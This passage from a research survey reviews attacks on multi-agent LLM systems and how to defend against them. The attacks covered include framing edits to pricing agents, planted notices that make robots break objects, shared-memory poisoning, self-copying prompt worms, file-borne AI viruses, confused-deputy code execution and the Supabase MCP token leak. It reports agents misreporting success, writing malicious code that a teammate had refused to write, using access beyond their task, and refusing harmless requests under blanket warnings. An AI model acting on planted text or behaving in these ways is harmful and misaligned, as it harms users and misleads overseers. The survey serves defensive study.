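They also tested two defences. Input canonicalization rewrites the market information in a standard form before the model sees it. Their version deletes any line labelled as a market signal, strips dollar signs and certain annotations, and converts cents to dollars. Decision boundary anchoring puts price limits in the system prompt and enforces them with a policy check that runs as ordinary code outside the model. The price must stay between $1.00 and $2.50, and it can't go below cost or change by more than 15 percent in a round.

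The most damaging comment was usually a single sentence about a stagnating market and weakening demand. The table shows the profit index with two firms.

| Model | No attack | Gloomy sentence | With canonicalization | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −1.41 | −1.85 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −1.45 | −1.74 |
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | +0.36 | −1.89 |
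| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | +0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | +0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | +0.59 | −1.09 |

The four small open models ended up selling at a loss, and the two GPT models lost nearly all their profit. Larger models were not reliably safer. Llama-70B's index fell from 0.05 to −1.83. Gemma-27B's index hardly changed, but the model was earning almost nothing before the attack. The index averages over both firms, and the rival usually cut its price almost as much as the target did, so the attacker probably lost money too.

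Format and order edits had smaller and less predictable effects, and sometimes raised profits. For Llama-8B, format edits raised the index by 1.28 on average, and order edits raised it by 0.99.

Lee and Park tested whether any extra sentence would disturb these models by putting three neutral sentences, such as a remark that firms set prices each round, under the same label. Across Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Gemma-9B, none of the nine comparisons with the baseline showed a statistically significant effect. The gloomy sentence lowered the index by 1.12 to 4.31 more than the neutral ones did. Llama-8B did show a drop of 0.74 when the neutral sentences were pooled, so extra text alone can have some effect, but the content clearly matters more.

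The baselines are less stable than the small spread within each set of runs suggests. Without an attack, Llama-8B scored −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in the control experiment. The fall after the gloomy sentence was large in both experiments, so the main finding holds up, but the exact size of the effect is not very reliable.

Canonicalization brought five of the seven models in the table, all but Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, closer to their baselines than anchoring did. This result is weaker than it looks because the filter deletes lines by their label, and the attack always used that label. A rival who put the same remark in another field might get past the filter. The filter also doesn't change prices written in words or the order of firms.

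Anchoring stopped the target from selling below cost, but it did not restore profits. Prices seem to have fallen to the floor and stayed near it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was worse with the defense than without it. Lee and Park also tried three comments written to undermine the price limits, and none did more damage than the original gloomy sentence. They wrote these comments by hand, so a systematic search might find more damaging ones.

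Simple classifiers trained on internal vectors from four of the open models perfectly separated prompts containing the edits from normal ones in every condition tested. But the classifiers were trained to detect these particular edits, and they can't distinguish a malicious comment from an honest one.

### False facts and misleading truths

Liu and colleagues' attack relies on false facts. The text gives the wrong location for the book, and looking at the room would reveal the error. Most of Lee and Park's format and order edits present true facts misleadingly. Since 147 cents is the same price as 1.47 dollars, comparing the edited version with the source would reveal no error.

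The gloomy sentence is harder to classify. Lee and Park treat it as framing because the agent already has the demand formula. But the sentence is also untrue, since demand in the simulation never weakens, though it is too vague to contradict any single number in the record.

Cautious wording can make an agent more likely to reject a true claim. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 on pairs of claims that differed only in how confident they sounded. The models got true claims wrong 14.5 percent of the time when the wording was cautious and 6.8 percent when it was confident. Cautious wording made little difference to how often they caught false claims. An attacker could therefore suppress an accurate report by making it sound tentative.

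In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues planted false claims in search results. The models reached wrong verdicts most often when the claims read like neutral news reports (54.8 percent), and less often when they were formal and full of citations (42.4 percent) or resembled rumours (36.9 percent). A false entry in a world server may be persuasive for the same reason, because it too is written in flat, factual sentences, though nobody has tested this on current models.

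### Is this prompt injection or ordinary bad data?

A human clerk who receives a false account number will also pay the wrong person, and few people would call that an injection. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) implicitly support this objection in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, where they define indirect prompt injection as acting on a command from a source that has no authority to issue it. The notice about the supplier's bank contains no command, so it falls outside the definition.

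Zhang and colleagues extend the idea of authority from commands to decisions. They define an injection as content meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. The buyer has no authority over the refund, so a false refund total is an injection. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, the buyer would be the right source, and a lie would be misinformation. In the town, a supplier who exaggerates the quality of its flour spreads misinformation, while a visitor who announces the supplier's new bank account attempts an injection.

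Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, treat the problem as a separate failure, which they call judgment manipulation. They require that

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

where $J$ is the agent's decision, $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the data the agent must read, and $\delta$ is any change to the data that leaves the correct answer the same. A pricing agent that reacts to 147 cents differently from 1.47 dollars breaks this rule. A robot that goes to the wrong shelf because of a false record may not, since a perfect reasoner with the same record would go there too.

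The objection is mostly right about false state, because a better model would have little chance of detecting a record that is false but consistent and correctly formatted, unless it could check the world another way. It is mostly wrong about market signals, since an agent that knows the demand formula has no good reason to change its price because of a unit or a vague remark.

The label matters because each one suggests a different remedy. If the problem is bad data, the designer should validate the data and compare it with other records. If it is injection, the designer should limit which decisions each source can determine, even when its data looks fine. If it is poor judgment, the designer should train the model or make its input more uniform. A shared world state probably needs all three remedies, because each leaves gaps.

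A source check establishes who wrote an entry and whether that party is authorized to decide the matter. *Fake News, Real Crashes* argues that no filter on content alone can separate fabricated news from real news, because the features that make fakes persuasive also occur in real reports. It recommends verifying where the news came from and limiting the size of trades. In the town, write permissions could stop visitors from changing payment details, and data labels could mark everything on the notice board as a visitor's claim.

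Such checks need records that many systems don't keep. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found that studies of manipulated inputs do not log which inputs each decision used or where those inputs came from. Source checks also fail if the attacker has corrupted the legitimate source, as in Liu and colleagues' attack, where the false values come from the component that normally supplies them.

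Before a robot acts on a location, ordinary code can compare the text in its prompt with the world server's stored record. This catches changes made between the server and the model, but detecting a false entry in the server's own database would require a second source, such as a fresh sensor reading. The check also can't verify information the server doesn't store, such as a supplier's bank details.

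Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that when nobody can check a claim, an agent faces a trade-off between falling for attacks and refusing honest requests. Two situations can look identical to the agent even though the claim is true and acting on it is right in one, while an attacker made it up in the other. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability $p$. It then falls for the attack with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability $1 - p$, so lowering either error raises the other. The proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur. Each new way to verify a claim, such as a signed message or a call to the supplier, removes some of them.

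**Fixed input formats.** *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) splits the agent into a part that reads untrusted text and a part that chooses actions. The first can pass the second only restricted types of data, such as whole numbers and yes-or-no values. A whole number can't contain a command, but it can still be wrong. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a model extract only the fields a task needs and check their format and logic. These checks could catch a negative price or an impossible date, but Liu and colleagues' false entries would probably pass because they fit the format and agree with one another.

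A strict format is a better defence against misleading presentation because it gives every price the same unit and every list the same order, but it also discards information. Lee and Park show that if two inputs differ only in a comment that ought to change the agent's beliefs, an agent that sees only the cleaned input cannot tell the inputs apart. A town that reduced its notices to numbers would block a visitor's gloomy remarks about trade, but also a true warning that the mill had burned down.

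## How does one planted entry affect other agents?

If the gardener in the invented town reads a malicious notice and believes it, the baker may still be safe, depending on how text passes between them. The designers may have put both agents' observations in one prompt to save money, so the model processes the gardener's notice when it chooses the baker's next action. The software may have stored the notice in a memory that both agents use. Or the gardener may tell the baker about it. A designer can close the first route for fairly little money, but closing the other two deprives the agents of information they need.

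### Several agents in one prompt

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied LLaMAR, a system that uses language models to plan for a team of household robots. At each step, a Planner breaks the user's task into subtasks, an Actor picks every robot's next action in a single model call, and a Verifier judges which subtasks are complete. The Actor's prompt lists the robots' observations in a fixed order (Alice, then Bob, then Charlie).

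The robots worked in a simulated kitchen and ran on GPT-4o-mini, with a limit of 30 steps. In the team experiments, the robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, while the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg. The attack was a notice claiming that the mug and egg were contaminated. The researchers added its text directly to a robot's observations, as if a camera had read it from a sign. A real camera would misread some signs, so the researchers treat their rates as upper bounds. The study has 252 runs, usually five per condition, and ordinary code checked what had broken.

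With one robot, the notice achieved 70 percent of the attacker's goal on average, compared with 20 percent for a bare command in the same place. When the goal took four steps, ending with a knife shut in the microwave, the same kind of notice achieved only 15 percent of it.

With a team, the effect on the other robots depended on which robot had received the notice:

| Team | Who received the notice | Teammates that acted on it | Team finished its own task |
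|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots | Alice, first in the prompt | Bob in 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
| Two robots | Bob, last in the prompt | Alice in 0 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Three robots | Alice, first in the prompt | Bob in 3 of 5 runs, Charlie in 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 runs |
| Three robots | Charlie, last in the prompt | Neither, in 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |

In the first row, Bob's own observations contained no notice, yet Bob averaged 2.0 harmful actions per run, compared with Alice's 0.6. Alice mostly kept carrying food. In three of those five runs, the team achieved the attacker's goal and also finished its own task, so a monitor that checked only whether the food reached the fridge would not have detected the attack. A monitor that looked for harmful actions would have flagged Bob as the source. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore recommend tracing each action back to the input that led to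 it.

The paper attributes the one-way spread to prompt order, arguing that the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reaches a notice in Bob's observations. This doesn't quite fit the system the paper describes, in which the Actor reads everyone's observations before it writes any action. The model may instead tend to give odd jobs to robots later in the list. When both robots received the notice, Bob still averaged 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4. The names always came in the same order, so the runs can't distinguish the effect of the notice's position from the effect of the robot's position. The paper advises placing agents that read untrusted text last. This has almost no downside, but the evidence for it comes from one model.

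The more thorough fix is to give each robot its own Actor call, containing only that robot's observations. In a new comparison with the notice in Alice's observations, Bob acted on it in 60 percent of runs with the shared call and 0 percent with separate calls. But Alice's harmful actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run, because the model could no longer assign the task to Bob.

Each condition had only five runs, and the shared-call test with Alice as the target gave 100 percent the first time and 60 percent the second. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap as wide as three runs in five against none would occur by chance about one time in six. Although its size is much less certain, the effect is probably real, because separate calls remove the notice from Bob's prompt and a three-robot version also showed no spread in five runs.

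### Shared memory

Separate calls did not completely isolate the robots, which still shared a task description, a list of subtasks and a memory. In three of the five runs, the Planner responded to the notice by adding a subtask such as breaking the mug to Bob's list. Bob ignored the added subtask each time, apparently because it conflicted with the task of putting food in the fridge.

Nagaraja and colleagues then tried twelve rewritten notices. Eleven, each run once, did not make Bob do any damage. The twelfth contained the claim that the egg was contaminating the food Bob was carrying, which made breaking the egg look like part of Bob's job. The Actor copied this claim from Alice's observations into the shared memory, which Bob's prompt included. The claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasoning in four, and Bob acted on it in one.

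In that one run, Bob finished the food task at step 13 and broke the egg at step 26. Until then Bob had acted correctly but for the wrong reason, putting food in the fridge to protect it from contamination. The paper suggests ending a robot's session as soon as its task is done. That would be hard to apply in a simulated town, where the simulation continues while the baker is idle every evening.

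One success in five runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. The study also tested one small model from 2024, in one kitchen with at most three robots and no filters. It shows that a claim can reach an agent through shared memory even if that agent never saw the original, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen with a current model.

In many agent systems, one planted entry can reach several other agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of group chat in AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, where every participant reads the same message history and so receives any poisoned message. It also warns that developers often neglect to give each agent a separate memory area because a common one is more convenient. However, poisoning a shared store can have only a weak effect, as it did with the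 blackboards in Terrarium.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, tested a defence for systems in which agents have private memories and can promote entries to a shared one. An attacker who controls a few ordinary-looking agents writes false "experience" into memory. The entry may do nothing for several rounds until another agent retrieves it, with no suspicious message in sight by then. MAPLE-Guard checks an entry at four points:

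1. **Writing:** ordinary code rejects the new entry, quarantines it, adds a warning to it or lets it through.
2. **Retrieval:** the code filters what an agent's search returns before the text enters the prompt.
3. **Promotion:** the code decides whether a private entry may enter the shared memory.
4. **Reuse by another agent:** the code checks that the entry is still active and that this agent may see it.

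The first three checks use a risk score

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k r_k$$

where each $r_k$ is a warning sign between 0 and 1 and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The two heaviest signs, with a combined weight of 0.44, concern where the entry came from and how it has moved between agents. Others look for wording that gives orders or vouches for itself. Promotion has the strictest limit. A score of 0.34 blocks an entry from the shared memory, while retrieval allows anything below 0.48 if no other rule objects.

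The tests used teams of eight agents over three rounds, and the attacker controlled three agents in each team. The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B, one of the two models tested. Damage is the share of honest agents' final answers that drew on a poisoned memory and failed the task. PIGuard is an existing injection detector that Xiong and colleagues adapted to screen retrieved memories.

| Benchmark | Damage with no defence | Damage with PIGuard | Damage with MAPLE-Guard | Tasks solved: none / PIGuard / MAPLE-Guard |
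|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.1% | 55.6% | 5.8% | 22.0 / 14.7 / 56.2% |
| LongMemEval | 67.8% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 38.2 / 55.4 / 42.3% |
| AppWorld | 68.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 24.1 / 24.8 / 95.3% |
| CSQA | 28.7% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 75.1 / 78.5 / 78.7% |
| InjectAgent | 84.4% | 32.3% | 56.1% | 14.8 / 60.5 / 33.3% |

MAPLE-Guard performs clearly better on two benchmarks, slightly better on CSQA, and worse on InjectAgent. With the two defences combined, agents solved 69.6 percent of LongMemEval tasks, more than with either one alone.

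In a separate set of AppWorld runs, damage was 0.1 percent with all four checks and 21.6 percent with only the retrieval check. On LongMemEval, removing the promotion check from the full set did the most harm, raising damage from 0.9 to 14.5 percent, which makes sense because promotion spreads one agent's problem to all the others.

These results depend heavily on feedback that a real system may not have. After each task, MAPLE-Guard raises or lowers the trust it assigns to the memories that the agents used, depending on whether their answer was right. In the experiments, that judgment came from the benchmark's answer key, and a town has no answer key for most of what its agents do. Without this feedback, the share of AppWorld tasks solved fell from 88.4 to 67.7 percent, close to the 65.0 percent for retrieval filtering alone. The attackers also did not know about the guard, and the guard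 relies on accurate records of where each entry came from. With 50 agents instead of eight, it reduced damage only from 24.3 to 21.8 percent.

### Messages that copy themselves

An agent can also pass a planted instruction to another agent in a message. The instruction travels far only if each agent that receives it sends it on, so some attacks tell the agent to forward it.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, gave an early demonstration of planted text spreading from one agent to the next. They built chains of agents in which the first read an email, web page or PDF and the others summarised, edited and rewrote the result. The planted text told each agent to drop its task, do a job suited to its tools, and repeat the text to the next agent. When every agent could see the full message history, instructions that did not copy themselves also spread fairly well. When each agent saw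 only part of the history, the non-copying instructions rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version still worked, though about 20 percent less often than with full sharing.

Copying also made the attack more fragile. The data theft attacks required agents to find data, carry it and send it out. In these attacks, on longer chains with full sharing, the version without copying did about 8 percent better on average. GPT-3.5 often garbled the instructions it was supposed to repeat. GPT-4o ignored more attacks but carried out the rest more accurately.

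Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with a memory modelled on Smallville's. They overrode one resident's system prompt, as if a player had taken it over. The planted text reached all 10 agents after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 after about 11. It spread this way because of a weakness in how the memory was scored. A model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10, and the planted text included a request for the top rating, which GPT-4o gave it. When the researchers left out the request, the rating averaged 1.94 and the text died out after about three turns. The scoring model was therefore a second target for injection, which a designer could remove by computing the score with ordinary code.

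As a defence, Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name before each message, which lowered the attack success rate by only 5 percent. Marking text from other agents with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76 percent succeeded after the researchers adjusted the attack to disguise the symbol. Using both measures together stopped every attack the researchers tried, but they had written those attacks by hand and expected that an automated search could find better ones.

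Later attacks also survive a restart. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes one in which a message causes an agent to edit its own configuration file. The agent's software loads that file into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the planted text has the developer's authority. The file also contains an instruction to add the full planted text to the agent's messages in shared channels.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in teams of six coding agents. One agent's system prompt promoted a cause, and a search process had refined the prompt to make it spread. Concern for whales spread easily. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The text spread much less when it had to pass through one agent to reach the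 rest.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran chains of up to ten agents, in which each agent met the next briefly and kept only its files. The planted text often kept spreading while its meaning changed. In one chain, a message about American dominance ended up as a note about depending on Linux. Such changes are a bigger problem for an attacker who needs a particular bank account number to arrive intact than for one who wants chaos. Adding a short warning to the system prompt made agents almost immune. The researchers describe the risk as real but currently limited.

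That immunity may not extend to every team, since a model that resists attacks in its prompt may still follow a compromised teammate. In tests of robot teams, *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a perfect score of 100 for resisting attacks in its prompt. Once malicious influence was circulating in the robots' messages, the same model scored 0.62 for infectiousness and 0.77 for obedience.

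In 2026, OpenAI searched for self-copying prompt injections in its own training environments and found them. It used an automated attacker whose goal was to make a model repeat the injection where others would read it (CBINEWS, *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*, 2026). In the simplest case, an email contained instructions to reply only in Spanish and quote the whole email, so the assistant's reply carried the same instructions to its recipient. The attacks worked on models including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls and is training future models to resist such text.

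### Spread through shared files

Agents can pass text on without a message channel. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), every simulated user has a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot contact each other and only read and write files that their users exchange. A planted file contains instructions for an assistant to remember a goal and send everything it writes through an outside service. The attacker runs this service and uses it to insert a fresh copy of the attack into each file. This keeps the attack's meaning from drifting, because the assistant has to remember only the goal and the service's address.

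The tests used 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 assistants, and each run had one planted file. A hop is one transmission of the goal, so hop 1 is the transmission from the planted file to the first assistant that takes up the goal.

| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Chance of continuing at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
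| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

The last column corrects for runs that ended before the attack had died out. If the chance of continuing is a constant $p$, the share of runs that reach hop $h$ is

$$S(h) = S(1)\,p^{\,h-1}$$

This share halves about every two hops for GPT-5.6 Luna but hardly falls for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted files, the attack reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants even with Luna.

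A few files caused many of the infections. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end the outbreak, because the assistant can pick up the attack again from the next file it reads. A town's notice board could spread an attack in the same way if agents post on it as well as read it.

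These results look much worse than those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, but this attacker also had an outside service and text tuned separately for each model. The tuning took 4,002 trial jobs for Luna. The software had no defences switched on. A list of approved outside addresses would block the service, so the assistants would have to copy the attack from memory, which they do less accurately. A simple classifier that checked entries before they went into memory caught every infected entry from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

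### Warnings that make agents less helpful

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how short warnings meant to stop planted instructions from spreading affect cooperation between agents. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles, including one that could operate a robot. After work had begun, an attacker sent one agent an instruction designed to cause an explosion. For the attack to succeed, the instruction had to pass from agent to agent until one of them ran the dangerous code.

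The researchers compared two kinds of defence. Safety instructions in the system prompt told agents to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" were false memories of safely handling an unrelated malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent refuses malicious requests, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop them from spreading. To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models.

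| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents treat almost anything unusual as suspicious. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, they prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7 percent to 26.1 or 16.7 percent. On average, the vaccines caused no such drop, perhaps because they show the agent an example of a malicious request, while a general warning leaves it to guess what one looks like. But the vaccines were not reliable for every model. GPT-4o-mini caused an explosion in half of its simulations with or without the passive vaccine.

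The loss of cooperation may therefore come from the type of warning rather than from security itself. The measure of cooperation is also narrow, since teams can work well together without accepting many odd requests. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Peigné and colleagues tested only simple attacks. Tests of a warning added today should still include harmless requests, because a team that refuses everything would look perfectly secure if tested only on attacks.

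### What agents lose when they share less

Isolation doesn't rely on an agent's judgment, because text that never enters a prompt can't mislead the model. But isolation also keeps out useful text.

Separate prompts are probably the form of separation that adds the least overhead, but a team of twelve still needs twelve model calls per step instead of one. No single call includes the whole situation, so two robots may set off for the same tomato. When Nagaraja and colleagues separated the Actor calls, the share of food items that reached the fridge fell from 80 to 60 percent. Some of that fall probably came from Alice doing the damage that Bob had done before. Because every run was attacked, the experiment doesn't show how much separation would reduce performance without an attack.

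With separate memories, each agent has to discover for itself what a teammate already knows. Nagaraja and colleagues expect that private memories would block the route their twelfth notice used and make coordination worse, but they tested neither claim. MAPLE-Guard's checks are a compromise because they still allow sharing. Without an attack, the checks changed the share of tasks solved by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points across ten combinations of model and benchmark. This suggests that selective sharing need not reduce performance much, although answering benchmark questions requires less coordination than moving around a kitchen.

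Messages are the hardest to give up because an agent far from a fire in Hyodo's simulator can learn about it only from other agents. An agent that ignored messages could walk into the fire. Designers can still restrict which agents can message each other, and restrictions built into a system's structure can work well in combination. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four architectural defences together cut the attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent in a test of 14 attack routes on a six-agent system.

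In the town, the designers could start by giving every agent its own prompt. The world server could share facts that it records itself, such as who is in the square or whether the bakery is open, because no visitor wrote them. Text from visitors could stay in the memory of the agent that read it until it passes a promotion check. The check's strictness should depend on what the receiving agents can do. A false fire alarm wastes a few minutes for an agent that can only walk and talk, but a false message may lead an agent that can pay to send real money to a stranger.

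## Why do permission checks pass when nobody authorised the action?

Suppose a visitor to the invented town posts a notice telling the baker to cancel Friday's flour order, and the baker emails the mill to cancel it. The visitor has no access to the baker's email account, but the mail service delivers the email because it carries the baker's credential and the baker is allowed to send email. The visitor therefore gets the request to the mill without breaking any permission rule.

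### A compiler with two sources of authority

This kind of failure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in a system directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

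A compiler had permission to write to the directory that held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered several patches and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to the system directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but that wasn't the only sensitive file there, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until the company gave the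 compiler the licence.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. It used the licence to do something that only the customer wanted. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify one file and grant the right to write to it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

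### Ambient authority in an agent

Ambient authority means rights that apply to everything a program does, no matter who prompted it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* apply the term to Hardy's compiler. The operating system checks whether the compiler can write to the billing file, and that check succeeds regardless of who chose the file.

An agent that reads a shared world state while holding a user's or operator's credential is in much the same position:

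| Hardy's case | The town |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The baker |
| The licence to write to the system directory | The credentials for email and payments |
| The file name that a customer supplied | The notice that a visitor posted |
| The operating system's check | The mail service's check |
| The lost billing records | The cancelled flour order |

The mail service checks two things. The first is whether the request comes from the baker's account, and it does. The second is whether that account may send email, and it may. The second check is a function

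$$\text{allow}(p, a, o)$$

where $p$ is the account, $a$ is the action and $o$ is the object of the action, in this case the mill's address. Now suppose that the town's operator, and not a visitor, tells the baker to cancel the flour because the bakery will be closed on Friday. The account, the action and the address are the same as before, so the function has to return the same answer. The person who wanted the email isn't one of its inputs. Both checks can therefore be correct while the action is one that nobody with authority over the bakery asked for.

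This kind of check can still stop an attack that needs an unusual object, such as an unknown account to receive a payment, but not one that consists of an ordinary action at the wrong time.

The agent differs from the compiler, mostly in ways that make the agent easier to misuse. Only someone who ran the compiler could misuse it, and only by filling in a file name. The visitor doesn't run the baker, and can use the notice to suggest any action the baker has a tool for.

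The compiler's programmers also knew which authority they meant to use for each file. Before Tymshare turned to capabilities, it added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use when opening a file. If the compiler had selected the customer's authority, its attempt to open the billing file would have failed. Hardy was still dissatisfied, because some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The baker's software could similarly let the model choose between acting for the operator and acting for a visitor. But the model would have to know whose wish it was carrying out, and Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that models often get this wrong.

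### From an agent that reads to an agent that runs code

The town's designers could take the payment tool away from the gardener, who never needs it. But this offers limited protection if the gardener can still ask the baker to pay someone.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this kind of detour in teams that divide the work among specialised agents. One agent reads files, another browses the web and another runs code. In most of the teams, an orchestrator, itself an agent, decides who acts next. In the simplest version, the attack goes like this:

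1. The user asks the team what is in a file that an attacker wrote.
2. The reading agent opens the file and finds a fake error message, according to which the contents are visible only to someone who runs the file as a program.
3. The reading agent returns this message as the result of its work.
4. The orchestrator treats the message as a report of a failed step and assigns the file to the agent that runs code.
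5. That agent runs the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

The attack works even though the reading agent has no tool for running code. The system's designers also intended each handover, since a reading agent should report errors and an orchestrator should try another way when a step fails. Triedman and colleagues describe the reading agent as the confused deputy, because its report makes the attacker's request look like a teammate's. The agent that runs code fits Hardy's description at least as well, since the attacker uses that agent's authority.

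The experiments used three open-source frameworks for building such teams: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the main experiment, the attack began on a web page that directed the team to download the malicious file. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the team ran the attacker's code. Each figure covers 60 runs, ten for each combination of three fake error messages and two wordings of the user's request.

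| Framework and method of choosing the next agent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| Crew AI, default orchestrator | 62 | 43 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |

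The paper gives averages of 45 to 64 percent for the five rows, but its figures for individual models average about 49 to 77 percent, apparently because AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files were swapped.

The third row is the most surprising, because a team that works in a fixed order has no orchestrator to mislead, yet the attack worked there at least as well as in most of the other teams. Every agent in these systems sees part of the others' history, which was probably enough for the code-running agent to pick up the fake error on its turn. Removing the orchestrator's discretion would therefore not remove the weakness.

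When the user directly asked for the same kind of remote-control program, teams using GPT-4o refused in 72 percent of runs and never ran one. They ran the attacker's version in 58 to 90 percent of the web runs. The two Gemini models never refused the direct request, so the comparison is less informative for them.

Three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1 percent of runs. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack is a separate threat from indirect prompt injection. This seems too strong, since a fake error message that demands a particular action is an instruction placed in data. The older templates are also worded differently from the new attack, so we can't tell how much of the difference in success rates comes from the route between agents and how much from a better disguise.

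One agent's refusal did not always protect the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs (the paper gives no exact count), the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. The warnings were not in a form that any later step depended on.

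The four models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't turn on any special defences, so the success rates probably don't apply to current models. But the handovers are part of the frameworks, so a better model doesn't change what each agent may ask of the others.

### A support ticket and a key to the whole database

Supabase provides databases on which customers build applications, and its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server lets an agent work with them. In July 2025, the security team General Analysis demonstrated an attack through this server. Willison (2025) quotes and discusses the demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

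In one demonstration, customers submitted support tickets through a web form, and an application stored them in a table. A developer asked the coding agent Cursor to list the latest tickets. An attacker had submitted one with instructions for the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the tokens by opening the ticket.

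The database had row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each role may see or change. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an article by a company that sells access control, sets out the roles:

| Who | What the role allowed |
|---|---|
| The customer | Creating a ticket and adding messages to it |
| The human support worker | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
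| The developer's agent | Running any command on any table |

The agent could therefore read every table, although listing tickets requires only one. It could also write to every table, and it used this access to send the tokens back. The human support worker, who reads the same tickets every day, had a much narrower role.

General Analysis said the agent's key bypassed row-level security. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the rules "remain fully enforced" and that the server had simply run with higher privileges. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the key belonged to a role that the rules exempt by design. The database checked the key, which did permit its holder to read the tokens. The system needed either a check that compared the agent's commands with the developer's request or an agent role with only the permissions that request required.

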